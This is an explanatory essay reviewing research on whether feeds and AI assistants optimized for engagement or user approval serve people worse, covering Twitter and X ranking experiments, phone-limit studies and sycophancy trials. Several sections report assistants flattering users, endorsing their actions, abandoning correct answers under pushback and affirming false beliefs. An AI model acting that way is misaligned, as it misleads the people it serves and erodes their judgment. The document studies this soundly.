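Coaching is worth ten times as much to a would-be writer as the essay is to anyone else, but even a would-be writer can choose it at most 100% of the time. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this kind of loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained assistant delivers. In the example, it is about 1.8. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 when people choose as reliably as they do in the example. The usual method can do far worse, because it fits a single set of scores to everyone and then has to keep the trained model close to the starting model. In the worst cases, its distortion grows exponentially with how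 reliably people choose.

These are worst cases and don't measure the loss in existing assistants. The calculation also requires comparing what coaching is worth to one person with what an essay is worth to another, and many philosophers and economists doubt that this is possible. It applies only to people whose requests look the same. If a student says she wants to learn, her request looks different, and the preference model can score the answers to it separately.

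## What do feeds optimized for engagement show?

Much of what we know about optimizing for engagement comes from social media. People on X write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A ranking algorithm chooses which posts each person sees, mostly by predicting which ones that person will click on, like, reply to or linger over. Researchers have switched this ranking off, reordered people's feeds, and paid people to stay off social media, so the evidence is richer than what is available so far for assistants.

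### How people can use something more and get less from it

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a social media user as having two sides. The impulsive side reacts only to the post on the screen, and if that post appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective side decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only after a post that doesn't appeal to the impulsive side. They treat the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. They also assume that the platform wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

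Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective side is still interested.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive side.

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of those costs W. So for someone who opens the app,

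expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, and the platform makes its posts steadily more tempting without improving them.

| p | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Visits get longer while the user gets less out of them. At p = 3/4, a visit would last eight posts and leave the user worse off by 0.5, so the user's reflective side stops opening the app. To the platform, the user's engagement appears to rise and then suddenly stop.

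Longer visits can also come with a larger benefit. If the platform leaves p at 0 and makes its posts interesting for longer, so that q rises from 0.8 to 6/7, visits again last seven posts, but the benefit is now 3.5. The platform observes the same visit length in both cases. Temptation isn't always harmful either, since tempting posts may be better posts. If v rises by 0.8 for each unit of p, the benefit rises from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 1/2. As p increases further, the benefit falls while visits keep getting longer, until the benefit reaches zero at a p of about 0.86.

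In this model, a return visit is better evidence of benefit to the user than a long visit, because the reflective side decides whether to come back. That gives some support to companies such as OpenAI that discount time spent but count return visits. But a return shows only that the user expects some benefit. Someone who gets 0.5 from each visit comes back just as someone who gets 3.5 does. Real people also often open an app without deciding to, and those returns are no more reflective than the scrolling.

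The model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but the numbers above are invented, so we need data to find out how often they do.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm chose for people with what those people said they wanted. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, roughly what an unranked feed would have shown. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

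The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Participants felt worse about their opponents after reading the algorithm's selection. They still liked it slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones, by 0.18.

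Users rated Twitter's ranked feed slightly better than an unranked one overall, but worse on politics. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but anyone who used that extra time to measure how much better the feed was would have missed the problem with politics.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had judged. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, and they made readers feel happier. However, the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones, hostility toward opponents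 fell as well, without any increase in tweets from the reader's own side. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, and nobody used the simulated feed for even a day.

This study is also hard to use as evidence of divergence because it compares engagement with approval, and either could differ from a person's ends. People who read a tweet and say on the spot whether they want more like it are giving an approval signal. Someone who wants to understand the other side's arguments might still answer "no" to every tweet that makes one.

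*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard closer to people's ends. The researchers asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and security, and had a language model identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts those users followed. The values in the posts matched the users' own moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and when the researchers repeated the study, the Republican figure was slightly positive.

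The kind of engagement seems to matter a lot. Users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Their replies fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, presumably because people reply to posts that annoy them. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. That would explain the mismatch between the feed and users' values, and if so, the problem is more the choice of which behavior to learn from than learning from behavior at all. But the researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, and few of them were replies. They say the explanation still needs an experimental test.

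### Time people would rather have back

Divergence matters less if people can ignore what they don't want. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied whether people can use their phones as little as they would like. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and used a phone app to record how long each participant spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

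Some participants, chosen at random, could use the app to set daily time limits that were hard to override. Nobody paid them to do so, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the end. The group as a whole cut its use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks, which suggests they expected to later use their phones more than they wanted to when they chose the limits.

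Another randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that people use the apps partly out of habit. Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of the time people spent on these apps.

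That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants had volunteered for a study of phone use near the start of the pandemic. It also attributes less than a third of the time to a lack of self-control. People who cut back reported less procrastination and less lost sleep, and those who received payments also concentrated better, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. If the lost time had been seriously harming them, we would expect these measures to improve, though perhaps not within a few weeks.

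People can also use a product more than they would like because everyone else uses it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The choices could have real consequences, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly. On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But if all participating students at their university, themselves included, took the four-week break, the average TikTok user would pay $24 for it and the average Instagram user $6. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the app around.

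The $55 reflects each student's comparison between life on TikTok and life as the only one not on it, so by itself it doesn't show that TikTok was doing these students a lot of good. In the team's 2026 brief, *Product market traps in social media*, fear of missing out is the most common reason users gave for staying on an app they wished didn't exist. Navigation apps showed no such pattern, so the students weren't simply hostile to technology.

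The share of users who feel this way is less certain. Asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, fewer than the 60% who would pay for a break. Among Instagram users, 57% said they would prefer a world without it, more than the 46% who would pay for a break. Only about half of the students who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those most attached to the apps may have dropped out.

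Neither study shows that ranking for engagement is to blame. The apps in the first study included web browsers, and the students in the second might fear missing out on Instagram even if it showed posts chronologically. Like the trials that compare an assistant with no assistant, these experiments changed how much people used a product, but a test of shortfall has to change what the product is optimized for.

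In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. A control group kept the normal ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, including some that promoted posts that appealed to both parties, pushed down insults or added news from reliable outlets.

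Across all five alternatives, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being and knowledge of the news didn't change. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.04 standard deviations, mainly because of the alternative that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes.

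If ranking for engagement harmed users a lot, one might expect at least one of five quite different rankings to make them noticeably better off, but the experiment found no such improvement. However, it could change feeds only on computers, and most people scroll on their phones. Its alternative rankings were also designed to reduce political hostility, which is good for a country but may not be what people use Facebook for. None of these experiments gave people a feed ranked by their own stated goals and kept it in place for months.

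The alternatives also had little effect on use. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Either X's own ranking wasn't very good at holding attention, or it was optimized for something else. Milli and colleagues mention a workshop where experts from seven platforms agreed that asking users about individual posts and using the answers in ranking can improve retention. In those cases, the platform kept more users by giving more weight to what they said they wanted.

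### Do feeds change what people care about?

The largest experiments on whether feed ranking changes people's politics detected no effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the new feeds had substantially different political content and people used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party didn't detectably change. Stray and colleagues list similar results from related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources they agreed with.

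Studies in which people left a platform have found somewhat more effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which giving up Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, leaving during the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Donald Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that the Meta experiments had tested the wrong change, because switching off a feed may not undo the influence it has already had. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before, so for them the ranked feed was a change.

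Those who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved to the right on current issues. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration, crime and inflation, and 25% of them considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched away from the ranked feed showed no shift in either direction. The accounts people followed may explain the difference, because posts from a followed account keep appearing whether or not ranking is on. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

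Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, which is that people who had actively chosen a chronological feed may differ from everyone else and react differently to the same posts.

This experiment comes closest to showing a change of ends, because it measured what people thought a government should deal with first. I still hesitate to call it one, because someone who ranks crime higher after reading about it may have learned something, and may stand by the new ranking after thinking it over. Participants' party loyalty and satisfaction with life didn't change. It is also unclear whether engagement was responsible, since X's algorithm favored conservative posts and the researchers warn that its effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

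The phone experiment offers some evidence that the apps did not change people's ends. Participants had used the apps for years, and habit clearly affected what they did, but most still wanted to use the apps less and acted on that wish as soon as they had a convenient way to. We can't tell whether the ends of the 22% who set no effective limit changed, since they may have been content all along or may have stopped minding. To find out, researchers would have needed to ask them what they wanted before they owned a smartphone.

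### From feeds to assistants

People use assistants repeatedly, as they do feeds, and companies measure whether users return. Kleinberg and colleagues' main point therefore applies to both: what someone does in a tempting moment is weak evidence of what they would have planned to do.

The signs of trouble may be different, though. In the model, users lose by staying too long, but the student's impulsive choice is to ask for a finished essay, and her visit is short. The model better fits someone who keeps chatting with an assistant until three in the morning because each reply ends with an inviting question.

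Users also tell an assistant what they want, at least for the next few minutes, whereas Milli and colleagues had to survey people to learn what they wanted from their feeds. But a request can be as impulsive as a click, and a student who types "write my essay" reveals little about what they hope to be able to do in five years.

Some users pay for assistants by the month, and deciding to renew a subscription is more deliberate than reading one more post. But people may pay for an assistant without being better off for it, as the students who wanted $55 to leave TikTok show. Competition could create a similar trap with assistants. If her classmates all hand in polished essays, the student may feel that she has to use an assistant to keep up, even if she would rather that nobody on the course had one. Researchers could test this with Bursztyn and colleagues' method, by asking students how much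 they would need to be paid to give up their assistants for a term while their classmates kept theirs, and then how much if the whole class gave them up together.

The findings about political hostility carry over least to assistants, because they depend on angry posts by other people and on accounts that users keep following, and an assistant has neither. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform choosing among millions of posts to a host who can engineer chips to suit a guest's weaknesses. But an assistant has a freedom that a feed lacks, because it writes each answer for the person who asked, while a ranking algorithm can only pick from what people have already written.

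The difference between the effects of switching X's ranking on and switching it off also matters for studies of whether assistants change people's ends. Taking an assistant away from people who have used it for three years might change nothing, even if the assistant changed them a good deal in the first three months. It would be more informative to find people who have never used an assistant, ask them what they are trying to do with their lives and work, and give one to half of them at random.

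## Do users approve of help that serves them worse?

Some people who ask an assistant for advice later tell it how things went, which gives some evidence of whether the help served them. Researchers have also run experiments in which people talk to either an agreeable or a critical assistant, or practice a skill with AI and then take a test without it.

### What users rated highly

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They were looking for situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which people's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

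Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation could distort a user's beliefs if Claude confirmed a doubtful claim, their value judgments if they left moral questions to Claude, and their actions if they handed over decisions that depend on personal values. A language model rated each conversation on four levels, from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

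Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software, the most common topic. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were dating, and Claude gave them the exact words and told them how many hours to wait before sending the message. The users had asked for this and usually accepted it without objection.

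Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. The pattern held across topics, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate conversations about love more generously than conversations about code.

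They also looked for signs of actual harm. Some users had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement, and some of them seemed to have ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Users who seemed to have acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some of this second group had sent a message Claude drafted, then come back to say it didn't sound like them and they wished they had trusted their intuition.

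It makes sense that people mark down help once they see that it hurt them, and that someone who still believes in a conspiracy sees no harm to mark down. But the low ratings are also partly a product of the method, because the researchers used regret as one sign that an action went against a user's values, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. People who regretted a message but never mentioned it to Claude don't appear in these cases.

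The high ratings are suggestive evidence that what users approve of diverges from what serves them. They would be stronger evidence if we knew that the conversations had served people badly, but we know only that they had the potential for harm. A shy man who gets help wording an apology may have received what he needed. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The study covers only one company's users who chose to rate. It can't show a shortfall, because it doesn't compare Claude with a differently trained assistant, and it can't show that training on approval caused the behavior.

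The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says its models became less sycophantic from one generation to the next. If so, the rise may owe more to what people brought to Claude or to who chose to leave ratings. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations.

### What a preference model rewarded

Training directly on those thumbs-up ratings would probably encourage more such conversations, so Sharma and colleagues checked whether a preference model used to train assistants had the same bias.

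The researchers generated 3,600 conversations that ended with the user inviting the assistant to overstep, such as by asking it to confirm a suspicion or make a personal decision. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew a disempowering reply from a model instructed to give one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers chose the best reply from larger and larger sets, which imitates the effect of training an assistant harder on the preference model's scores.

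With the preference model, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed, whereas raw user ratings might have increased it. But the model sometimes scored disempowering replies higher than the alternatives among the 32 replies.

This part of the study is the most relevant to training, and it gives little support to the claim that training makes the problem worse. But it used artificial requests and tested a signal that a company had already tried to improve. It also selected among finished replies rather than training a model on them. The model that labeled the replies was unreliable, sometimes giving nearly identical advice different labels because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best."

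### How often assistants take the user's side

Someone who describes a quarrel to an assistant gives only their own side, so an honest adviser would sometimes have to disagree with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 language models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. It reports that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the people did.

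That figure is a difference in percentage points. Among replies that took a clear side, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models about 87% of the time on average, more than twice as often. The Decoder reports gaps of 38 to 55 points for individual models.

Most replies, however, took no clear side, and the calculation leaves them out. These include replies that answered the question without commenting on what the person had done. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts for each model. The table shows shares of all replies, calculated from those counts, for people and six of the models.

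| Who replied | Endorsed the action | Disapproved | Took no clear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 7% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 2% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3% | 86% |

The 11 models varied considerably in how often they endorsed an action, and Mistral-7B did so slightly less often than people. But every model told the person asking that they were in the wrong less often than people did, in at most about 7% of replies compared with 19%.

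The human replies aren't a neutral standard, because they came from advice columnists and from Reddit comments that readers had voted to the top. Those readers had no stake in the quarrel and may have enjoyed a harsh verdict. Still, the contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that a person's own ratings reward agreement more than an outsider's do.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had ruled against the poster in every case, but on average the models cleared the poster in 51% of them. Random guessing would also have cleared about half the posters, so we can't tell from this number alone whether the models were flattering people or judging poorly. It would help to know how often the same models blamed posters whom readers had cleared.

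The team tested these models in 2025, and newer ones still give way to users in some settings. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to correct answers about the climate from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection.

Comparisons like these show that agreeable advice is common, but they don't measure whether it pleased the people who asked for advice or how it affected them.

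### Hearing that you were right

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves on one side of a quarrel. Reddit readers had ruled against that side, but the participants didn't know this. Each participant then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers.

In the third experiment, 800 people each talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. Both versions were polite, but the researchers had instructed one to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable.

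After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one. They were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise try to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

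The effects on people's judgment were larger in the imagined quarrels. A warm tone didn't change them, and neither did telling participants that a human had written the reply. One reason for the effects may be that the agreeable assistant rarely asked users to consider how the other person saw things. Fewer than 10% of its messages in the live chats did so. Participants don't seem to have noticed. In their written impressions, 7% of those with the agreeable version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those with the critical version.

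The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral assistant. The agreeable version may have made people stubborn, or the critical one may have made them unusually contrite, and the experiments don't show how much each contributed. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that participants often took them as support. They also fed the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, which endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeable version did. The agreeable version therefore resembles what people use, but few people use an assistant that condemns whatever they tell it.

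Whether these results show divergence depends on what participants wanted. To help people remember a conflict, the researchers gave examples, including one of someone who hadn't invited a sibling to a small party. An assistant that makes an apology less likely works against that person's ends if they want to stay close to the sibling, but refusing to apologize might be wise if the sibling has been cruel for years. The researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which either side could have a reasonable case, and they didn't ask what participants wanted from the conversation. In the imagined quarrels, outsiders had at least judged who was at fault, but the participants had no relationship to lose.

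The experiments also don't establish a shortfall, because they measured intentions a few minutes later. Nobody checked whether people apologized or were still speaking to their friends after a year. The experiments do isolate the effect of agreeing with people, because both versions came from the same model with different instructions, but they don't show whether training on approval causes ordinary assistants to agree so much.

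People's preference for the agreeable version was also fairly mild. The critical version still scored about 5 out of 7 for quality, even though it was told to consider the user immoral. But strong enough training can turn a mild preference into a large difference in behavior, as the example of the essay and the outline showed.

### A chatbot that argues back

Hall and Hart (2026) included an ordinary assistant, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the study, reports that 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot. One chatbot validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings.

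People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thoughts in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

These results are evidence of divergence for anyone who wanted to think a problem through, since people enjoyed one chatbot most but felt they learned most from another. But some participants may have wanted comfort, and the validating chatbot may have served them better. Hall and Hart also didn't test whether anyone learned something true or later made a better decision. People may write more when challenged just because they have to defend themselves. The study therefore doesn't show a shortfall. It also didn't vary how the chatbots were trained, and the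 ordinary one may have been agreeable because of its sample answers or written rules.

The participants seem to have recognized some value in a conversation they enjoyed less, whereas students in the Harvard physics classes felt that they learned less from the sessions that taught them more. A company that asked the participants how much they learned would have picked the challenging chatbot, while one that asked which they would rather use again would have picked the validating one. *LLMs as Oracles* found a smaller shift of this kind when it asked people to judge answers with a purpose in mind. Some divergence may therefore come from the question on the rating form, which is easy to change.

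The behavior itself may also be easy to change. Lee describes a study by De la Rosa and Madisetti that tested eight models in 1,280 conversations with simulated users who had delusions. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs merely to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%. A company that added such an instruction would still have to find out whether its customers would tolerate it.

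People do act on this kind of advice. In a South Korean survey that Lee cites, 44.1% of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had consulted it about their mental health or for counseling. Of those, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show how many would have made the same decision anyway, or how many were right to make it.

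### Quick answers and later tests

The student with the deadline wanted to save an evening's work, not to be praised, but that work was also how she practiced.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practicing math. One group used an ordinary chat version, another used a tutoring version instructed to give hints without giving away the answer, and a third had no AI. During practice, students with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the group that had practiced without AI, while students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as that group.

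Students who had used the ordinary version didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutoring version overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A developer who relied on their opinions would have had no warning that the ordinary version was doing harm.

This trial is better evidence of a shortfall than the studies of advice, because it compares two assistants on a later result that matters. It shows that a differently designed assistant would have served the students better, assuming they wanted to learn math, as their school certainly wanted them to. But because both assistants ran on the same underlying model and differed only in their instructions and teaching material, the trial doesn't show that training on approval or convenience made the ordinary one give answers so freely.

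Judging the two assistants by convenience might well have favored the wrong version, since reading a solution takes less effort than working from a hint. Judging them by practice scores would have favored the better one. Those scores would have been misleading only in the comparison with no AI, where the ordinary version looked like a large improvement.

Adults learning on the job face a similar choice. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. On average the AI group didn't finish significantly faster, so many of them gave up some understanding without saving much time. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations, or asked about the code it had written, learned more than those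 who left the work to it.

This comparison is between AI and no AI, so it can't isolate the effect of what the AI was trained to optimize. It also can't show that every participant was worse off, because a programmer who will never use that library again loses nothing by forgetting it, like the classmate who only wanted the credit.

People may be content with help that teaches them little partly because they don't examine it closely. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* describes a study that gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an AI whose answers were sometimes wrong. They accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. Users can't rate an answer down for a mistake they haven't noticed, though the study measured deference, not approval or learning.

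AI help doesn't always get in the way of learning, as *Coach not crutch* and Contractor and Reyes's trial showed. The effect seems to depend on which effort the assistant saves. A student loses little if the assistant finds her sources faster or explains a paragraph she has read four times, but if it decides what to argue, she misses the practice of working that out herself.

### Users who notice, and users who are glad of it

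Not all users welcome flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. One person building a company tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported every one. Another had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, and lost all motivation after deciding the praise was empty. A user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave statistics about illnesses on request, even though reading them made the anxiety worse.

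That last complaint describes divergence from the user's point of view. They got what they asked for and knew, at least afterwards, that it wasn't what they needed.

Many of these people tried to change how the assistant behaved. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions for making it less agreeable. Some users told it to challenge their reasoning, and others learned to ask questions without hinting at the answer they hoped for. One switched to a competitor and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. Another trained themselves to skip the compliments. A person who writes "tell me what I'm overlooking" is stating an end, and a developer could learn more from that instruction than from the person's clicks.

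But about as many discussions were positive about this behavior as negative (9.96% against 9.46%). These are rough counts based on word lists, and people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit aren't typical users. Some of those who were glad of ChatGPT's support had little support elsewhere. They wrote that it had helped them recognize abuse, get through a crisis or stop criticizing themselves, and a few credited it with saving their lives.

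If those accounts are accurate, the users approved of help that benefited them. A woman whose partner has spent years telling her that she imagines things may need to hear that her memory makes sense, and a chatbot that constantly challenged her would serve her badly. But her gratitude would look the same in the data as that of the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who thanked Claude for alerting them to a conspiracy that didn't exist. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would need to know what was happening in the users' homes.

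Approval is easier to trust when users can soon see the results, as buyers did in the shopping trial. Emotional support seldom has such clear results. Two of the Reddit users argued about a woman who had found ChatGPT a comfort during her divorce, though by one account it had only flattered her and never disagreed. One worried for her, and the other replied that this was exactly what she had needed. Neither knew what kind of life she wanted after the divorce, or how she would have managed with an adviser who sometimes told her she was wrong.

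## Do assistants change what users want?

The claim that assistants change users' ends is the hardest of the three to test, partly because people often describe their own ends badly. The cause of a change is also hard to isolate. A woman who talks to ChatGPT every night through a divorce may want different things from life by the end, but divorce changes people even without a chatbot, so her case can't show whether the assistant contributed.

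### What a change would look like

If the student's ends change, she might say she wants something different, or she might keep the same stated goal and only act differently. Another warning sign would be wanting to use the assistant more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or even less.

Wanting a product without liking it shows that the product has created a want that the person's enjoyment doesn't explain. This gap between wanting and liking is easier to measure than a change in someone's values, but it doesn't prove that the person's ends have changed. Many smokers crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy and still want to quit, and most people in the phone experiment still wanted to use their apps less.

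A study's length also limits what it can find. *Constructive Alignment* describes preferences as layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values. Hunger can change what someone wants within the hour, whereas values tend to last. A month-long experiment could therefore detect a new craving but miss a slow drift in values. The paper also cites evidence that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when they were unsure beforehand. If so, a first-year student who doesn't yet know what she wants from college may be easier to influence than a working novelist.

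Studies of conversation logs have not settled the question. Sharma and colleagues found no cases in their December 2025 sample where users' value judgments were actually distorted, but they did find such cases in their feedback data.

### Wanting more and liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on liking and wanting. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had their own experiences and acted as if they cared about the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss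 either personal matters or government policy.

On a 100-point scale, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

Every week, participants also reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended, the researchers' main measure of wanting. Sadness averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month with every version, and slightly faster with the warm ones. By the end, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and its warmth made no detectable difference to their interest in companionship a month later. The interest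 seems to have developed only with repeated use.

The rise in sadness is harder to interpret than the rise in interest because it came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People can be sorry to lose something without having become dependent on it.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Their figures imply that about 68% wanted it more by the end and 41% liked it less, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would have shown both. The 23% is therefore not by itself evidence that wanting the assistant became disconnected from liking it.

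Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When Kirk and colleagues compared warm, personal conversations with cold, political ones, one more in every 11 did. The first result only just reaches statistical significance, and that was with a one-sided test, which is easier to pass.

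Over the month, the warm versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection, and the small lift in mood after each conversation faded.

This experiment compares versions of one assistant, as a test of training should, but none of them was trained on approval. A developer who collected ratings after a single conversation would have seen the 11-point advantage and might have made the assistant warmer. After a month, the advantage was 4 points, a weaker reason to make that change. The researchers didn't ask participants about their goals in life, so we don't know whether their increased interest in AI companionship, a new want, displaced anything they already wanted.

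### Friends, family and the chatbot

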